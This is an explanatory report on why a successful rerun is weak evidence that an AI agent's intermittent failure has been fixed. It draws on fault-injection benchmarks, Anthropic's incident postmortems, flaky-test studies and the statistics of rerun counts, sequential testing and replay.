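Researchers invented the faults in these experiments, but at least the visible errors resemble problems found in real systems. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 types of problem to a public bug report or a published study. In one report, the agent framework LangChain set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool.

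The evidence for silent faults is weaker. Amazon's documentation confirms that stale reads occur in its own databases. But Mazumder and Lia wrote their data-quality scenarios themselves, and a language model generated the corrupted data in ToolMaze. The finding that agents handle silent faults worst therefore depends on the least realistic part of these tests.

Scoring rules can also be artificial. Zhou and colleagues replaced the response to the first tool call with an error in every test of this kind, and accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average across 21 models. An agent got credit only if it then made the correct call again. But one of the errors was for invalid or expired credentials, and a sensible agent might well respond to that by stopping and telling the user. Some of the drop may therefore reflect reasonable behaviour.

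A bug report also shows only that a fault has happened, and the available figures give little indication of how often such faults occur. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports in its *State of AI Engineering 2026* that about 5% of requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. These figures cover requests to the models, not to the tools that agents use.

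Studies that count tool errors suggest that visible errors explain few failures. In *EmailBench* (2026), only four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls returned an error, but it failed far more tasks than four errors would explain. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, working on business software, had similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. Agents apparently recover from most errors they can see. Some of the remaining failures could come from faulty tool responses that showed no error, but the model's own mistakes could also cause failures without tool errors.

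In the formula for overall failure probability, these experiments estimate how often an agent fails when a condition occurs, but not how often the condition occurs. The agents in AgentCheck failed about 53% of the data-quality scenarios. At that rate, a fault that affects one run in 1,000 would cause a failure in about 0.05% of runs, and one that affects one run in 20 would cause a failure in about 2.6%. A shop can't tell from its error logs how common such faults are, because a stale response is logged as a success. To find out, it would have to compare a sample of its agent's tool responses with what the records should have shown at the time.

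## What have intermittent failures in deployed systems shown?

Faults in live services are harder to study than planted ones, because companies usually keep the details private. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed reports on periods when its Claude models worked worse for some users and normally for others. In both cases, many reruns would have succeeded even though the fault was still there.

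### Three server faults in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September. The earliest began on August 5, when routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for contexts of a million tokens. Those requests got worse answers. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 misrouted more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

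The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next because a different server handled it. An engineer who pasted a failed request into a new session in mid-August would have reached a correct server about 99 times in 100, and even in the worst hour about 84 times in 100. A good answer would not have shown whether the routing fault remained. A retry in the same conversation was less likely to help because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an engineer who tested there would almost certainly have missed it.

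The next fault came from a configuration error on August 25, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. Most reruns would have succeeded. Unlike a stray Thai word, a syntax error looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and a successful rerun would have seemed to confirm that it was one. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

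### How a workaround hid a deeper fault

The history of the remaining fault begins in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Its engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding, since parts of the calculation ran at different precision and produced different results for which token was most likely. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary.

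The workaround had been hiding another problem. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. At worst, this method should have made small errors among the unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. While the workaround was in place, a rerun could succeed because of a patch meant for a different problem, and the result would not reveal this.

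After August 26, the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so an engineer who turned on those tools to find the fault could have made it disappear. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and undid the change there anyway. That was sensible, because a fault this erratic can easily fail to appear during an investigation. Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is much better evidence that the fault was fixed than any number of good answers would have been.

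Anthropic had run benchmarks and tried changes on small groups of users before releasing them widely. Its evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change.

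InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, complaining that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests for the compiler fault, only code that printed the outputs. The complaint is fair for the approximate method, which engineers can check against the correct result without running a whole model. Such a test would not have caught the routing fault, which depended on live traffic.

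### A fault that needed an hour's break

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces about a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. In one, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change after users objected. The other two are more relevant to reruns.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits and tool calls. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning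 from the current turn. It kept working, but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices.

To see the failure, an engineer had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then keep working in it. A rerun in a new session, or in an old one after a short break, would have succeeded despite the fault. Even a test that waited an hour could have missed the fault if it checked only the first request afterwards, because the program was supposed to clear the reasoning at that point.

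The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10. It has not published the share of users affected.

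### An instruction with a small cost

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's request. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final response. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints continued, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

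In this case, almost any rerun of a task that the agent usually got right would have succeeded, even with the instruction still in place. No single task could have revealed the loss. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of identical setups can differ by as much, so a full benchmark might have missed it too. Anthropic doesn't state how many runs its figure is based on, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

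Users found some of these problems themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which showed Claude moving from reading first towards editing first. A single session would not have revealed that shift. The article also reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn it. It treats the success of this user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of better output is weak evidence.

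### Server, surrounding software or model?

Random token choice alone can produce a bad answer. In the 2025 incident, the servers malfunctioned or received requests meant for other servers. In the idle-session case, the servers worked correctly, but Claude Code sent the model a context that lacked the model's earlier reasoning. These failures can all look the same to a user, and a rerun can succeed after any of them.

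Engineers can look for a server fault by running the same model and prompt on a second implementation that they trust. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, studied 70 resolved cases in which vLLM and a similar serving program, SGLang, returned worse output without any error message. In one case, vLLM made a mistake in limiting which earlier tokens Google's Gemma 3 could attend to, which lowered the model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations. Across the 70 cases, about 19% of the causes were pure rounding effects, and the rest were mistakes in the software. Gu and colleagues built a tool that compares the two implementations step by step and reports where they begin to diverge. Customers of a closed model can't do this, because they have no second implementation to compare.

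Bug reports also suggest that engineers should not be too quick to blame failures on the model's randomness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 reports about four agent programs and found that only 255 (8.4%) depended on a particular response from the model. One of these was a crash in Google's Gemini-CLI, after which every further message in the session returned the same error. A new session would have worked until the crash happened again. The 8.4% figure can't be applied to agent failures in general, because the sample contains only reports that attracted discussion or a proposed code change, and someone who gets a plausible wrong answer may never report it. In 108 of the 255, the agent had failed without any warning.

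*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team found no single large cause for complaints about its coding agent. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A sampling bug had also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team could investigate individual complaints because it had started to link user feedback to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. Such records let engineers compare failure rates between servers, whereas a rerun may use a different server from the original run.

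### Lessons from flaky tests

Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale with flaky tests, which both pass and fail on unchanged code. In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022), 335 professional developers said they mostly deal with these tests by rerunning or rewriting them. Microsoft's build system retries a failed test once by default. If the retry passes, the system labels the test flaky, files a bug report and lets the build continue.

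In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) examined what happened to flaky tests in six Microsoft projects. The most common cause of flakiness was a test that checked a result before the operation behind it had finished, much like the refund agent's stale lookup. They ran 637 known flaky tests 500 times each, on the code version where each had first proved flaky. Only 119 of them both passed and failed, while the other 81% gave the same result every time.

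Developers who can't reproduce a failure often guess at a fix. Lam and colleagues picked five tests that developers had "fixed" by making them wait longer, and ran each 100 times at several wait lengths. Four of the five never failed, even with much shorter waits than the developers had chosen, so Lam and colleagues conclude that those four fixes had no effect on how often the tests failed.

The data support a slightly weaker conclusion, because the four tests never failed in the experiment and so it could not have shown an improvement even if there had been one. Two of the tests originally had no wait, a setting Lam and colleagues never tried. The other two passed all 100 runs even with a shorter wait than the original. A developer who lengthened the wait and then saw the test pass would very probably have seen it pass without the change.

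Of 1,040 tests that developers had marked as fixed, four needed another fix because the first was inadequate. This count includes only failures that came back during the study and that somebody then dealt with again. In Qiskit Terra, a library for quantum computing, 52 of 62 flaky tests were flaky in more than one release, according to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025).

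The label "flaky" can also hide real faults. The Chromium browser project reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build through if any rerun passes. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), Haben, Habchi and colleagues found that tests that had been flaky at some other time caught more than a third of the faults introduced by new code. A team that ignored its flaky tests would have missed those faults. The number missed may be even higher, because Haben and colleagues counted a fault only if the test failed on every rerun, so they would have counted a real but intermittent fault as flakiness.

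### How common are such failures?

Case reports can't be used to estimate how common intermittent failures are. Somebody has to notice a failure, find its cause and decide to publish it, and an intermittent failure can easily go unreported at any of these stages. Even the 16% in Anthropic's first report is the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers in one hour, not the share of tasks that failed.

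Visible errors are easier to count than answers that are worse but produce no error message, which public status pages don't count. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), an entry on its public status page, recorded an error rate of around 10% for about two hours on June 16, 2026.

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's internal records from 2020 to 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the serious incidents, 10.7% involved a decline in the quality of responses, and 19.7% ended when the service recovered by itself. A rerun after such a recovery would succeed even though no engineer had fixed anything. Microsoft withheld the number of incidents, so these percentages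 can't be converted into a failure rate.

The closest available figure to a failure rate is an outside estimate of how often providers change their models without announcing it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and tracked the probabilities of the first token in the response. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected unannounced changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that average rate, an engineer who reruns a failure a month later has about a 7% chance of testing a system that has changed. The rate differed widely between providers, and the study included only services that reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output, so it also works on services that don't reveal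 those probabilities. Both methods detect changes, which may make a model better, worse or just different, so neither can show how often an agent fails.

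## How many successful runs support the claim that a failure has gone?

Suppose an agent fails at a request in 5% of runs, and an engineer makes a change that has no effect. The next run still has a 95% chance of succeeding, so its success is almost no evidence that the change worked. Ten successes in a row are better evidence, but they would still happen about 60% of the time with the failure rate unchanged.

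If every run fails independently with the same probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is the chance of one success multiplied by itself n times:

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ runs}) = (1-p)^n$$

This is pass^k with n in place of k. An engineer can use it to plan a test that an ineffective change would rarely pass, commonly less than 5% of the time. With a failure rate of 5%, the test needs 59 runs, which an ineffective change would have a 4.8% chance of passing. With 58 runs, the chance would be 5.1%.

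| Failure rate if the change did nothing | Chance that 1 run succeeds | Chance that 10 runs all succeed | Runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same 299 for safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates that 520 harmless responses should lower the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by less than a quarter.

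### Which failure rates does a clean series rule out?

Engineers seldom know the failure rate, especially for a failure they have seen once. They can instead ask how high the rate could be before a clean series became surprising. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good from about 20 runs upwards. The exact limit is 2.95% after 100 clean runs, 26% after ten, 63% after three and 95% after one. The engineer's single clean rerun is therefore compatible with an agent that gets the refund wrong nine times in ten.

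The 95% means that if engineers used the method on many agents, the true failure rate would exceed the limit in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an engineer also has to say how likely the different rates seemed before the test.

### How much should a success raise confidence in a repair?

Suppose the failure rate was 20%, and the engineer thinks it equally likely that a repair has removed the failure completely and that it has done nothing. A repaired agent always succeeds, while an unrepaired one succeeds 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the repair worked, after n clean runs, is:

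$$P(\text{repaired} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^n}$$

One success raises the probability from 50% to 56%. Three raise it to 66%, ten to 90% and 14 to 96%.

The probability that the failure has gone depends heavily on how likely the repair was to be right before any reruns. If the repair was a guess with a 10% chance of being right, 14 successes raise that probability to only 72%. In the refund story nobody repaired anything, so the probability starts at zero and stays there however many runs succeed.

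The example also leaves out partial repairs. If a change cut the failure rate from 20% to 2%, the agent would complete 14 runs without a failure 75% of the time, so 14 successes barely help to distinguish a partial repair from a complete one.

### Ten runs before and ten after

Suppose an agent fails three times in ten runs before a change and never in ten runs after it. If the old failure rate were known to be 30%, this would be good evidence that the rate had fallen, because an unchanged agent would have only a 2.8% chance of ten clean runs. But the 30% comes from just ten runs, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%. At 7%, an unchanged agent would have about an even chance of ten clean runs.

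Fisher's exact test allows for uncertainty in the failure rate both before and after the change. If the change did nothing, the three failures could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. The chance that all three fell in the first ten is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 10.5%. Adding the equally extreme opposite case, in which all three come after the change, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21. An ineffective change would produce a difference this large about one time in five. With ten runs on each side and no failures after the change, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least five of the earlier runs failed.

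Runs before the change are therefore as useful as runs after it, and the team has to do them before editing anything. Counting the failure that prompted the test would make the old failure rate look too high, so the team should leave it out.

### Rerunning until it works

An engineer who reruns an agent until it succeeds will end up with a success unless success is impossible. Counting the failed attempts helps, but if the engineer stops at the first success, the share of successful runs still overstates the agent's success rate on average. That share is 100% when the first run succeeds, 50% when the second does, 33% when the third does, and so on. It averages 69% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 26% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. An engineer can avoid this bias by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them.

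The same bias can affect a whole test. An agent with an unchanged 20% failure rate has a 4.4% chance of passing a test of 14 clean runs. If a team makes ten useless changes and repeats the test after each one, the agent has a 36% chance of passing at least once. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, likewise warn that a reactor's shutdown software will eventually pass a test if engineers repeat the test often enough, even if nobody fixes a fault.

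### A hundred live refunds or three stale records

These calculations assume that each run gives the failure a chance to occur. Suppose the shop's order lookup returns a stale record in 2% of live runs, and the agent refunds the wrong amount in 90% of those runs. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is 1.8%. The probability that a hundred live runs all succeed is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16%, and the engineer would need 165 runs to bring this below 5%. The next morning, when all copies of the database match, the failure rate is zero, and no number of runs that morning can expose the fault.

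If the engineer injects a stale record, each run has a 90% chance of failing. The chance that three such runs all succeed is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

Kaur argues that the value of a test depends on how much its results differ between a faulty system and a sound one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure triggers the failure in 90% of trials on a faulty system and 10% of trials on a sound one. A single clean trial is then as strong evidence that the system is sound as about 4,400 clean responses would be that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A procedure that triggers the failure equally often in both systems provides no evidence about which one is being tested.

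An injection can go wrong in that second way. Suppose the shop repairs the fault by changing the lookup so that it requests an up-to-date record. If the engineer inserts a stale record after the lookup, it bypasses the repair, so the agent will fail even if the repair works. To test this repair, the engineer has to delay updates to one copy of the database and let the lookup run.

Three clean runs with a stale record rule out a 90% failure rate, but an agent that mishandled half of all stale records would still pass all three 12.5% of the time. With 59 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate for stale records falls to 5%. Since stale records occur in only 2% of live runs, they would then cause failures in at most 0.1% of live runs. Showing the same with live runs alone would take about 3,000 clean runs. The 59 runs are enough only if the 2% figure is right and the injected records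 resemble real ones. If a sale raised the share of live runs with stale records to 10%, the 0.1% limit would rise to 0.5%.

### Why 300 runs of ten tasks are not 300 independent tests

Those 59 runs should use 59 different orders. An agent may handle a stale record well in one order and badly in another, and repeating the first order would never reveal this.

Suppose a team runs ten tasks 30 times each without a failure. Treating these as 300 independent runs gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. But if the agent always failed at a quarter of all tasks in use, a random selection of ten would include none of those tasks 5.6% of the time. The 300 runs therefore provide little more evidence about other tasks than a single run of each of the ten would.

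Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* with 16 models on 99 programming problems. Each model tried each problem five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either succeeded all five times or failed all five times. Treating the 495 runs for one model and prompt as independent would give a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems.

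The correction uses the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. With R runs per task, the interval has to be wider by this factor:

$$\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

The median ρ was 0.744, which gives a factor of 1.99. The 495 runs therefore carried about as much information about new problems as single runs of 125 different problems. If the question is only how a model performs on these same 99 problems, the usual interval is instead about twice as wide as it needs to be.

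The models in this study wrote code in a single response, so the figures don't carry over directly to agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and tool use. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation due to differences between questions, ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. It was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where about 70% of the variation was between runs of the same question.

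Published results can blur this distinction too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero failure results from AI developers. OpenAI's result is based on repeated runs of a single task, which the paper points out can't replace independent trials.

### How to divide a budget between tasks, conditions and repeats

For an average success rate, Mustahsan and colleagues split the uncertainty into two parts. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average is:

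$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If the total number of runs is fixed, so is the second term, and only more tasks can reduce the first. With 400 runs, and a variance between tasks five times that between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. (An earlier formula in the same paper divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. It would rate the two plans as equally precise.)

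An evaluator who followed this argument to its limit would run as many tasks as possible, once each, but then couldn't tell whether a second run of a task would give the same result. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, propose a compromise. With 880 tasks and 1,100 runs, they run every task once and then repeat 220 tasks, chosen at random before they see any results. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower confidence intervals than spreading the runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

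Cost also matters. If a new task costs c_p to create and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}$$

On the programming problems studied, repeating runs on the same problem became worthwhile once adding a new problem took more resources than about 3.5 runs. A new agent task often needs its own simulated data and a program to check the outcome, so several runs per task can easily be worthwhile.

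Some tasks need more repeats than others. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs gave the same result every time, and eight tasks that depended on timing accounted for most of the variation. The share of tasks that evaluators need to run also varies between benchmarks. According to *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026), 15% of the tasks in AppWorld were enough to decide which of two agents was better, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%.

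These methods are for estimating an average. To find out whether a particular failure has gone, a team should first set aside enough runs under the condition that caused it. Suppose the shop has 200 runs. It could use 60 on stale records, each with a different order. The other 140 could cover 112 different ordinary requests, with 28 of them run twice. If nothing fails, the upper limit on the failure rate with a stale record is 4.9%, so stale records cause failures in at most 0.1% of live runs. For ordinary requests the limit is 2.6%, counting each request once. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The shop would have strong evidence about the old failure but much weaker evidence about the agent as a whole.

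### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Many test programs report only a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict for agents, "inconclusive". The developer sets a required success rate, and the program uses the runs to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

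In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. Recalculating the intervals with Bhardwaj's formula (the Wilson interval) changes some of the published limits slightly but none of the verdicts.

| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

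The agent only just passes, since 179 successes instead of 180 would leave the verdict inconclusive. An agent with no failures needs 22 runs to pass at this required rate. A developer who reruns a task three times and sees no failure would get "inconclusive", because three successes out of three give an interval from 44% to 100%.

### What happens when a test stops early?

The 95% guarantee covers only one check of the results, made after a fixed number of runs. A developer who gets "inconclusive" after 50 runs will naturally add more and check again, but each further check is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak.

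*AV-AIVAT* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It uses results from poker-playing agents, adjusted so that the true difference was zero. An evaluator who checked an ordinary confidence interval after every hand and stopped at the first apparent difference would have wrongly claimed a difference in 61% of 2,000 trials. Half of these claims came within 59 hands.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results. Bhardwaj uses the oldest, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945, which keeps a running score. Suppose the developer wants to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Each success moves the score 0.118 points towards a pass and each failure moves it 0.693 points towards a fail, so one failure cancels about six successes. The score starts at zero, and the agent passes once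 it is 2.25 points in the pass direction or fails once it is 2.89 points in the fail direction. An agent can therefore pass with 20 successes in a row or fail with five failures in a row.

On average, this test needs about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 190 for a fixed-length test. (These figures come from Bhardwaj's formulas, but the published example gives 52, 34 and 109.) In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but no runs failed. The experiments therefore show how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, but not whether it would detect one that had got worse.

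A newer kind of test stays valid no matter when or why the developer stops. *AdapBench* (2026), which applies it to software speed tests, describes it in terms of betting. Suppose a developer starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still at least 20%. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 20%. If the developer bets on a new rate of 2%, each success multiplies the money by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. A developer whose money reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim with a 5% risk of error, however often they checked the balance.

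Fifteen successes in a row are enough. If one run fails along the way, the developer needs 27 successes. A fixed test of 14 clean runs would be slightly shorter, but a single failure would end it.

According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), such tests don't need independent runs either. They only require that, if the claim is true, each run has at least the stated chance of failing given everything that happened before. This helps with agents, whose runs may share servers, caches and data. It doesn't help if the test never includes a stale record, because the failure rate can then be close to zero in the test but not in use.

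### What reactor and aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers working on software that shuts down reactors or controls aircraft faced these questions long before language models existed. Littlewood and Wright describe a reactor protection system whose failure rate had to be below one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. Showing this with 99% confidence required about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure.

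Their paper asks what should happen if the system fails during this test and engineers repair it. The regulator's first idea was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the bad news in the failure. They give no credit for the repair, since nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and keep the failure in the count. The number of further clean demands then depends on when it happened:

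| Failure in the first test | Further clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| On the first demand | 6,634 |
| On demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| On demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

By the same reasoning, an agent needs 59 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 5%. If the first run fails, it needs 92 more without a failure. The earlier Bayesian example started from a far more favourable assumption, that the repair had an even chance of having worked. That assumption may be justified for an engineer who has traced the cause, but one who has changed a prompt without finding the cause is closer to Littlewood and Wright's position.

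Even Littlewood and Wright's rule isn't fully conservative, because after a failure late in the first test it requires a shorter second test. They therefore prefer to set the requirement as a probability of no failures in a given number of future demands, which always makes the next test longer. They also admit that neither rule covers a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no other information, software that has run for some time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for the same time again without failing. A similar calculation for counted runs assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After n successful runs, the chance that the next m runs all succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 successful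 test runs, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day therefore has about a 9% chance of getting through its first day without a failure.

Testing is impractical for confirming very low failure rates because it takes too long. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

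A shop might reasonably want fewer than one in a million of its agent's refunds to go badly wrong. By the 3/n rule, it would need three million clean runs to support that claim. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes an alternative for conventional programs, proving that most cases are safe and testing only the rest. The shop could do something similar with a check outside the model. If the payment tool refuses any refund larger than the amount the customer is still owed, according to an up-to-date record, the model can't overpay however it behaves. The shop would still have to verify the check, but that is much easier than verifying an agent because the check is ordinary software.

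### Which assumptions do agents break?

The reactor utility had a simulator that produced demands as they would occur in real use, and everyone agreed on how to recognise a correct response. Evaluators of agents often have neither. They may not know how often stale records or misleading summaries occur, and their checks can miss failures, as when Luan and colleagues' evaluator accepted a guess about snow in Chicago. If a check misses half of all failures, 59 clean results support an upper limit of about 10% on the true failure rate, instead of 5%.

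The runs may also depend on one another. A provider may return a stored response to a repeated request, or all 59 runs may happen in one quiet hour when every service is working. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. Bhardwaj tries to avoid stored responses by varying the temperature and seed between runs. Changing the seed does no harm, but changing the temperature can change the agent's performance, so the test would no longer measure the agent that customers use.

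The failure rate also does not stay constant. The provider may update the model, the agent's memory may grow, and earlier test runs may leave data behind. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate makes the problem even harder, because engineers then have to estimate the rate separately for each point in time. A series of runs without failures is evidence about the agent during the period of those runs, and it becomes less useful as the model and the tools change.

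Littlewood and Wright also considered a repair that fails to remove the fault. They thought this unlikely to cause trouble in practice, because engineers would rerun the failing case and notice. That is reasonable for software that responds to the same input the same way every time. But if an agent fails a case in 20% of runs, a single rerun would succeed 80% of the time even if the repair did nothing.

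## Can replaying the original run show that a repair worked?

The refund engineer's main problem was that the out-of-date record was gone by morning. If the shop recorded the tool response with two items and $120, the engineer can give it to the agent again at any later time, as often as necessary.

A replay tests only the parts of the agent that run live. If the engineer changes the payment tool but takes its response from the recording, the new code never runs, so the replay looks the same whether the change was good, useless or harmful.

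### What the recording has to contain

In what Khatchadourian calls a controlled replay, the experimenter freezes the environment or sets a rule for what each tool returns. Like a live rerun, it needs a record of the request, the model, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the starting data and the sampling settings that the program actually sent. Logs can be wrong about the sampling settings. Khatchadourian's logs showed temperature 0 for Claude models, but the requests did not include a temperature setting.

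A controlled replay also needs an ordered record of every call, with its arguments, and every response, including errors. The record must list each retry separately, because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure.

The ordinary code around the model can also depend on things outside the recording. Suppose the refund program rejects purchases more than 30 days old. A replay two months later would reject the order before the agent could make the wrong payment, and the engineer might conclude that the failure had gone. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system, ActiveGraph, that avoids this by requiring code to take times and random values from the log or a repeatable generator.

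An incomplete recording can look sound. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs, grouped in sets of three repeats. Even with every call deleted, the records in each set still agreed perfectly. A check for missing required tools detected the deletions in only the 24 runs whose task required tools. Comparing the records with a second record, made as each tool finished, detected them in all 48. The shop could similarly compare the refunds in its agent's recordings with the payment provider's list.

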